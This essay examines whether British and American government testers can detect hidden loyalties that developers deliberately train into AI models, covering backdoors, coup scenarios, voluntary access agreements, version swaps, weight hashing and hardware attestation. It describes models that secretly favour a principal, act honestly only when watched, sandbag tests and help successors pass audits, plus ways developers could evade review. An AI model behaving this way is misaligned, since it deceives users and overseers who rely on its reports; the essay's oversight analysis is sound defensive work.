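# Can government pre-deployment testing find loyalties that AI developers hide in their models?

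## Hidden loyalties and the government bodies that test AI models

An AI model has a hidden loyalty when someone has deliberately trained it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not told the people who use or audit it. Researchers call that actor the principal. The principal may be a person, a company or a state. Many papers use the term "secret loyalty" instead of "hidden loyalty".

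Hidden loyalties matter to governments partly because governments now use AI heavily. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, more than 60% of US federal employees use AI daily. The United Kingdom and the United States each run an institute that tests some of the most capable models before release, a practice known as pre-deployment review. Developers take part voluntarily, and the testers have mostly looked for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A loyalty planted on the orders of a developer's own leadership is harder to look for, because the company that provides the model for testing also has a reason to hide the loyalty.

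### Narrow and broad loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Joe Kwon and colleagues (2026), sorts loyalties along two dimensions, activation breadth and action breadth. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary from the research institute Forethought, describes the two ends of each. Activation breadth is how wide a range of circumstances brings the loyalty out, and those circumstances are called its activation condition. At the narrow end, one fixed phrase or signal sets the loyalty off. At the broad end, the model continually assesses its situation for chances to help the principal. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from a single act chosen in advance by whoever planted the loyalty to anything the model judges useful.

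Suppose a company called Halden sells a model that town councils use to summarise bids for road repairs. Halden's chief executive quietly owns a paving firm. The model has a narrow loyalty. It leaves out the firm's record of fines whenever it summarises one of the firm's bids, but it summarises everything else honestly.

Now suppose Halden had trained the model to look after the chief executive's interests in general. This is a broad loyalty, and it is much worse than the other kind. When a legislator's aide asks for a memo on competition law, the model makes the option that would hurt Halden look unworkable. When a journalist asks it to search leaked accounts, it skips the page that matters. Nobody at Halden specified either act in advance. When there is nothing to gain, or the risk of discovery is too high, the model behaves impeccably.

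In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted narrow loyalties in freely downloadable models. Auditors who had a realistic amount of prior information, but could only converse with the models, could not tell them from unmodified ones. It is less clear whether anyone can yet build broad loyalties. Kwon and colleagues treat this as an open research question. *AI Integrity*, from June 2026, says that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for someone across many situations, though they might gain both in the near future.

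### Backdoors, stated preferences and accidents

Security researchers have for years studied backdoors, which are closely related to hidden loyalties. In a standard backdoor, an attacker trains a model to produce a particular harmful output in response to a particular trigger, such as a string of characters. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that an attacker creating a hidden loyalty specifies a goal instead of a fixed trigger and behaviour, and the model works out in each context what would serve that goal. To do this, the model needs some internal representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, and it has to assess whether acting now would be prudent.

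The line between backdoors and hidden loyalties is not sharp. Halden's paving-firm model is nearly a backdoor with a beneficiary, and Kwon's contrast holds fully only for loyalties that leave room for judgement. There are also mixed cases, since a password might activate a loyalty that the model then chooses how to serve. The distinction still matters to testers. If the model uses its own judgement to decide when to act, searching for a trigger string will find nothing. But testers have fewer possibilities to consider, because a trigger could be almost anything, while only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful individuals are plausible principals. Testers can at least ask a well-defined question, such as whether a model is loyal to its developer, even if each such question takes a lot of work to answer.

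Openly stated preferences are easier to deal with. A developer might publish a rule that its shopping assistant recommends the company's own goods first, perhaps in its model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Regulators can then read the rule and customers can complain about it. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, and they ask for technical work on hidden ones because those escape such oversight. A slant, meaning a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards a commercial or political interest, can be open or hidden. The IAPS report ranks ideological bias as the least worrying form of tampering because ordinary evaluations detect it fairly easily. That seems right for a crude bias that affects every answer, but much less so for one that appears only when a particular company's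 contract is at stake.

Training can also leave a model with aims that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment, and some of those aims may favour the people who made it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes an aim's origin from its content and identifies a likely case of accidental loyalty in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 observers found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a hidden loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define it, because their definition requires intent.

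The essay points out that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be harder to identify. A developer whose model favours its chief executive can claim the tendency is accidental, and it may be difficult to disprove this from the test results alone.

### How developers make a model, and what testers can reach

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it is given. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer makes it a usable one by training it further on examples of good answers and reinforcing responses that human or automated graders score highly. The developer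 then runs safety tests, adds safeguards such as filters on conversations, and releases the model. Many companies use a model to work on their own research and software before they release it, and some models are never released. Using a model inside the company in this way is called internal deployment.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of what the company regards as one model can behave differently if the developer trained the model further between them. The developer, or a business that builds on the model, also usually starts each conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not normally see. The same weights can give noticeably different answers under different system prompts.

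How much outsiders can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Paying customers have roughly the same access, though testers may get a version with fewer safeguards. White-box access also lets testers inspect the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In principle, they could then look for signs that the model treats one person or company as special even when its answers are neutral. White-box access doesn't necessarily include the training data or the company's records of how it made the model.

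### When the company's leaders are the suspects

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of why executives deserve suspicion. It examines how one person or a very small group could use highly advanced AI to seize control of a state. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replace those people might not. A few leaders might also have sole use of the most powerful systems. The report's discussion of hidden loyalties matters most for testing.

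In one scenario, a company automates its own research, so that AI systems replace the staff who might have noticed something or objected. The chief executive tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and they obey. Those models pass the loyalty to their successors, one of which is eventually used in government offices or the armed forces. Careful testing when the military buys a model could come too late, because loyal systems inside the company would already have worked hard to get their successors through the tests. Officials, employees and foreign adversaries might also plant loyalties, but Davidson and his co-authors put executives first because of the power executives hold over their own firms.

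In April 2025 the authors also thought that planting a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult. The deception that developers could then train into models was basic and easy to discover, and planting a loyalty took a lot of technical work. That reassurance is weaker now because AI systems write and review a significant amount of production code and increasingly help to build their own successors, so fewer people would have to be involved. The coup remains a scenario, and a reader can doubt it and still worry about hidden loyalties that serve smaller aims, since Halden's chief executive wanted only paving contracts.

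The leadership case is hard because the usual defences assume an intruder. The essay on schemer motivations lists several advantages that defenders have over someone who plants an aim on purpose. The culprit has to reach the training process from outside, past access controls and code review, and is likely to leave traces in logs, data and weights. But these advantages belong to whoever runs the training process. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* even defines a secretly loyal AI as one whose loyalty is concealed from the developer, among others. When the developer's leaders order the loyalty, they conceal it themselves, and they also direct the internal auditors, control the logs and decide which copy of the model goes to the government.

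Someone who knows which auditing techniques to expect can also keep revising the model until it passes, and a developer can run as many practice audits as it can afford. Forethought adds that outside auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they are auditing, or too little access to a model's internals and training data. A model with a hidden loyalty might also underperform on tests if its principal tells it to, so that outsiders underrate what it can do.

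Some employees may refuse to help hide a loyalty in a model, or may disclose it. The threat of punishment can also deter executives, who could lose their fortunes, careers and freedom, whereas it can't deter accidental flaws in training. But deterrence requires a real chance of getting caught, and if insiders stay quiet, that chance has to come from outside the company.

### The British and American institutes

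The two government bodies best placed to provide it are both young, and both have changed their names. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised tests before and after release, so that developers were not "marking their own homework". In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on national security and crime, not bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The American institute dates from the same week as the British one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards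 and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and Giella (2026) describes the resulting confusion in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists work under the old abbreviation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for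 AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

### What a successful review requires

For either institute to stop a loyalty that a developer's leaders had planted, four things all have to go right. First, the reviewers have to receive the model that people will actually use. If Halden sends a checkpoint from before it planted the loyalty, even a skilled tester will find only a model that summarises road bids honestly. Second, the reviewers have to be looking for loyalties, and a body that tests whether models help with bioweapons may not be. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says that CAISI and other federal testers "can and should test for developer-favoring behavior".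 Third, they need a method that can find that kind of loyalty with the access they have. Fourth, they have to be able to act on the finding, whether by delaying a release, warning buyers or forcing a repair, because a private report to the chief executive who ordered the loyalty would achieve very little.

A review can be likely to fail overall even if each link is fairly likely to hold. For illustration, if each of the four links had an independent 80% chance of holding, a review would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a developer with something to hide can undermine several links at once.

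## What voluntary access agreements give reviewers

Suppose Halden has moved on from road bids and trained a general-purpose model powerful enough to interest both governments. Its engineers have planted a hidden loyalty in the model on the chief executive's orders. Halden decides whether to offer the model to either institute, and it negotiates what the testers may do with it, who reads the results and whether the release waits for them.

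### Offering the model

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, so developers in Britain can refuse to take part. Changing that would take legislation. Even so, they credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, citing the annual report of its parent department.

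But AISI's access faltered twice in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had never bypassed AISI before. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited a Telegraph story of 11 October. Cavanaugh and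 Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Neither episode suggests a planted loyalty, but both would help a developer like Halden hide one. If well-known companies sometimes skip British testing, Halden can skip it too without looking guilty.

American reviewers' access to models depends on separate memoranda of understanding that the US AI Safety Institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the memoranda are not legally binding, so a company could stop sharing its models without breaking the law.

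On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not separate tests done before release from those done afterwards, so the number of pre-deployment reviews is unclear.

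Five large companies have signed up, so a sixth of the same size would look odd if it refused. But Halden would still have to volunteer, because the other companies' agreements don't oblige it to take part.

### The terms of access

NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A released model will usually refuse to help someone break into a power station's network, which makes it harder for testers to find out whether it could. Sharing a model without safeguards takes trust, because the company is giving outsiders its product in its most dangerous form. But removing safeguards does little to expose a loyalty. Refusals don't conceal the favouritism in Halden's model, and a specially prepared copy may also differ from the one customers get.

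The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national-security experts convened by CAISI.

Much else about the terms is not public. NIST's announcement does not mention how long testers keep a model, whether they can inspect its weights or only converse with it, or whether they see its training records. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and they left out some frontier companies. Of the missing details, access to weights matters most for finding hidden loyalties, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors could not identify narrow loyalties through conversation alone. Outsiders have no way to know whether CAISI has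 more than black-box access to Halden's model. If it does not, it may be in the same position as those auditors.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump opened a second route on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 sets out a way for developers to show the government their strongest models early.

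Several agencies first build a classified benchmark that measures how capable AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

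The order sets a maximum of thirty days, so a developer could offer three days or none and still comply. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. According to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that clause rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But the same section creates the benchmark that a workable compulsory system would need.

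For Halden, the more important limit is that the benchmark measures hacking ability. If Halden's model is unremarkable at hacking, it never becomes a covered frontier model, however loyal it is to the chief executive.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. The order is less clear about the director's role. It assigns the benchmark to three departments jointly, with the NSA acting for one of them, and the "determination" it reserves for the director could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, the people who build the test also apply it, and nobody outside government checks their work.

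The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since no public criteria exist. Independent assessors would make the hacking benchmark more trustworthy, but they would not find Halden's loyalty unless someone also widened what the tests look for.

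### A framework that the public has not seen

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they roughly met the deadline. On 3 August 2026 a White House official told Reuters that the administration had settled the details of the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

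The White House testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It seems not to have been published since.

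Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers have read the framework, while developers of open-source models were mostly absent from the preview. The article is about a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the framework published. The benchmark is already classified, and there is a decent argument for keeping it secret, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass. But that argument doesn't explain why companies under review can read the procedure when independent researchers, who might notice what it fails to check, cannot.

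### Who hears about a problem

If the testers got Halden's model and, against the odds, noticed that it tilts its advice towards the chief executive, they would normally tell Halden. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that when the US institute signed its first agreements, it planned to give the two companies feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with its British counterpart. The 2026 agreements are also meant to support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements" and to give government a clear understanding of AI capabilities. Under Executive Order 14409, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

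Reporting a flaw privately to the developer makes sense when the flaw is an ordinary one. If a model will explain how to disable a water-treatment plant, only the developer can retrain it, so quick private notice protects everyone. For a planted loyalty, the same practice could be disastrous. Halden's leaders would learn which question had exposed the loyalty, retrain the model until that question no longer revealed it, and send the model back to the reviewers.

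Neither the order nor NIST's 2026 announcement specifies who else should receive a finding that implicates a company's own leaders. Reviewers could presumably approach the directors, a prosecutor or the agencies that buy the model. But the order makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the published text does not make clear how much those would restrict reviewers from warning outsiders.

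A later agreement might provide a channel for reporting such findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Among other steps, each company would work with an independent external auditor to assess whether its internal controls worked, and a committee of its board would evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

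A board committee that read the evidence could at least question a chief executive. But Rugaber and colleagues' description of the accord has the committee evaluating reports from internal and external auditors, and it doesn't mention government testers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor companies' compliance, according to ABC News.

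### Whether a release can wait

Neither institute has the formal power to hold back a model's release. AISI can't require developers to show it a model, and section 3(c) prevents the American framework from serving as the legal basis for a permit system. The US government still delayed releases in the summer of 2026.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces how the government intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI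 offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners instead of going ahead with a planned open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the broad launch.

The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view in June. But an analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory preclearance system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Both views can be right, because neither delay depended on the order for legal authority. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

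These precedents make the voluntary agreements somewhat stronger than their text suggests. A large American developer that refused a review might reasonably fear that officials would find another way to delay its model. But this pressure is unreliable. The Anthropic case arose from concern about hacking, and a model that secretly favours its own chief executive would be a much stranger target for export controls. Officials would also have to be willing to use improvised powers because of a finding that might be subtle and that Halden would certainly dispute, perhaps by calling the tilt an accident of training.

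### What the public learns

Even if reviewers found the loyalty and Halden quietly removed it, customers who had used an earlier version would want to know, and they currently probably wouldn't find out from CAISI. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking in August why its public reports on AI systems had suddenly ceased. ABC News contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles and share the data with the public.

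A less obvious harm of the halt is that outsiders can't tell a model that passed from one with a suppressed finding. If the reviewer published a report on every model it tested, a missing report would be a warning that something might have gone wrong. Without reports, a developer can advertise that the government tested its model, and buyers have no way to check what the tests covered.

CAISI also lacks a permanent director. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

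Finding a hidden loyalty may take weeks of skilled work on a single model, and CAISI has to spread its $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget, across the products of at least five large companies. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has recruited leading technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. But AISI has less leverage over American companies than CAISI, whose government can delay those companies' releases.

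### What voluntary access buys and what it costs

The most obvious advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. The US institute had agreements with two leading developers about ten months after the government announced the institute's creation, without waiting for Congress. NIST says officials drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. Reviewers also see models early, including some that the public may never use.

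Voluntary access can also encourage candour. A company that expects help with a flaw has good reason to hand over a version of its model without safeguards and explain what worries its own staff, but it may respond through its lawyers if it expects a penalty. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that CAISI's voluntary testing already lets the government protect consumers and businesses while avoiding "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". The institute has in mind, for example, a demand that a developer explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. This is a fair worry about giving any government the power to block a model.

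These advantages depend on the developer and the reviewer wanting the same thing. Anthropic gains nothing if its model helps a stranger make a bioweapon, so thorough testing for that danger serves both the company and the public. Halden's chief executive, however, would prefer a test that fails to find the loyalty hidden in the company's model.

The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the voluntary structure could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks. It treats these as weaknesses that could arise unintentionally, but a developer that had hidden a loyalty in its model could exploit them deliberately. It could keep the model out of the review, or submit it so late that the testers had time only for their standard checks on hacking and weapons.

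Reviewers also need the company's consent to test its next model. If CAISI's staff demanded Halden's training records because they suspected its chief executive, they would risk losing access to the company's later models. No public evidence shows that either institute has softened a question for this reason, but both have a clear incentive to do so. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the new framework may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests. Those questions are useful for finding a planted loyalty, but under a voluntary agreement Halden can refuse to answer them and release the model anyway, unless officials are prepared to stop it by some other means.

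## Which version of a model the reviewers see

Even when Halden agrees to a review, it chooses which version of a model to send. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, lists what a large developer typically has on its servers: multiple checkpoints, variants with different post-training, research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Unless reviewers can pick their own samples, they test whatever the company offers.

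Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and assuming the result applies to its other systems. A clean report on a checkpoint from before Halden planted the loyalty would be correct about that checkpoint, but nobody will use that version.

Their term "configuration drift" covers a different problem, in which the checkpoint stays the same but the system around it changes. That system includes the system prompt, input and output filters, the tools and search engines the model can use, its memory of earlier conversations, and the rules that decide which of several models answers a request. A company might change those rules only for some users or at certain times of day.

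For Halden's general-purpose model, the reviewed and deployed versions could come apart in five ways:

- Halden trains the model further after the review and releases the result under the same name.
- It makes a special variant for a large customer, such as a transport ministry, and the reviewers only ever see the standard one.
- It rewrites the system prompt.
- It routes some requests to another model, perhaps a cheaper one when its servers are busy.
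- It updates the model a few months after release.

Honest companies do all of these things, so none of them would look suspicious. AISI lists significant model updates, new tools and fine-tuning for specific domains among its reasons to test a model again after release. But it can only retest if it learns about the change and the company gives it access again.

### Cases in which the versions differed

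There are several documented cases of outsiders testing a different version from the one the public received. None of them suggests a hidden loyalty.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had seven days of access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and evaluated it. METR says it received the checkpoint a week before the release. OpenAI warned that the production model's scores might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

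OpenAI ran evaluations on a near-final checkpoint of o1, an earlier model, and on the version released on 5 December. According to *Scope of testing*, a repost of part of the o1 system card, the company made "incremental post-training improvements" between the two, which helped the model follow instructions and formats, and determined that the earlier results still applied. That was probably right, but OpenAI was judging its own changes, and Halden could describe the training that planted its loyalty in the same words.

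Outside testers sometimes see a worse model than the public gets. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said most of Apollo's findings arose because that version obeyed harmful system prompts too readily, a fault the company had not yet corrected. Apollo's test of the early version could not show whether the correction worked.

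Neighbouring versions of a model can behave very differently. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a later Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulation runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. This change was an improvement, but a review of Mythos 5 would also have missed an equally large change for the worse.

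Developers can do better than this. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It used both through an API, an interface for sending a model requests over the internet. An API doesn't reveal which weights produce the answers, so METR would have needed other evidence to confirm that it had the final checkpoint.

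The most instructive mismatch involved a public leaderboard, not a safety test. LMArena ranks models by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. In an April 2025 statement about Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted "was a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes.

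LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the submitted version of Maverick consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. AINews reported that when LMArena rescored Maverick using the public version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta had not lied about the version. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. People were still misled. LMArena could correct the misunderstanding because Meta had published the weights of the ordinary version, which let anyone run it. If a company like Halden keeps its weights private, outsiders can't repeat that check and need another way to confirm that the model they reviewed is the one in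 use.

### A hash of the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash, and it should be infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. A reviewer could calculate the hash of the weights it tested and later compare it with the hash of the weights Halden deploys.

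This works only if the reviewer calculated the first hash itself or watched the company calculate it. A reviewer with only black-box access never handles the file, so Halden could supply the hash of any model it liked. Somebody also has to calculate the second hash on computers that Halden controls. If the two hashes match, the files are identical, but that doesn't prove that Halden's servers are using the file.

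Hashing takes very little computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, describes a design that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer. The mathematics is mature, and software companies have used hashes for decades to show that a download is genuine. But a trustworthy way to get the second hash is still undeveloped. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking deployed models against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They add that this is much harder during training, because the weights change too often to provide a stable hash to check against. For that stage they recommend cryptographically signed records of each checkpoint.

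They also want several people to approve each deployment, with independent verification that the model matches an authorised checkpoint. At Halden, though, the approvers might all work for the chief executive.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to link a hash to the answers that customers receive. The provider publishes a hash of its model, then records some of the model's intermediate numbers as it answers each request. An auditor later picks answers at random and checks the calculations behind them. The records take up only about a kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word). But the paper's analysis of cheating concerns a provider that wants to save money, whose best strategy is to keep honest records. It doesn't cover Halden's chief executive, who would willingly pay extra to get a loyalty past the auditors.

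### Hardware attestation

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Phones use such areas to protect fingerprint checks, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The processor can also prove to someone far away what software it has loaded into the area, a process called remote attestation.

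The reviewer sends the processor a fresh random number. The processor replies with a report that contains this number and a hash of the software it loaded, and signs the report with a secret key built into the chip. The random number stops the company from replaying an old report. The reviewer then checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

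*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses this process to link an audit to the model's later answers. The auditor loads its tests into a sealed area and the developer loads its weights, both encrypted so that neither party sees the other's. The system runs the tests and publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the weights and tests. When customers later use the model, another sealed area checks the weights against that record, runs the model only if they match, and attaches a signed proof to each answer.

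Hashes can also differ for an innocent reason. Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a new hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the sealed area does the compression and signs a statement linking the two hashes.

With attestation, a reviewer can get evidence that particular weights, running on particular software, produced a particular answer. The reviewer needs the reference hash, the list of approved software and the manufacturer's public key, but doesn't need to keep the weights. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip's design, that list and the manufacturer's own systems. The evidence also covers only the answers that come with a proof, so Halden could attest its public service and run the ministry's variant on ordinary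 machines, unless the ministry insisted on proofs too.

The overhead depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 on general-purpose processors, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens inside the sealed area and $2.61 outside it. An uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a graphics chip, the kind of processor companies normally use for AI. They expect a version that runs on suitable graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured a far smaller overhead on a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Protection reduced a small Llama model's output by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once and by about 15% when it handled one.

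A few percent would be a small burden for any company, but that figure comes from small models on one chip, and frontier models run on many chips together. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the protected graphics hardware they considered could not yet spread a model over several chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried secure evaluations on protected H100s, though only with small systems that were not in production. Brundage and colleagues use four assurance levels to grade how much confidence an audit supports, and the highest includes hardware attestation. In January 2026 they thought that level might be feasible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier, because developers have to install the hardware and agree to issue the proofs.

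### Comparing the answers

A reviewer that can only converse with a model can still compare its answers before and after release. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the deployed service, several times each, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The test then calculates how far apart the two sets of answers are:

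distance = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

x and x′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the deployed service, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. E is the average over many pairs. If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets as often as within them, so the distance is close to zero. The distance grows if the models differ, because answers then match less often across the sets.

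In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as compression. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the weights Meta had released.

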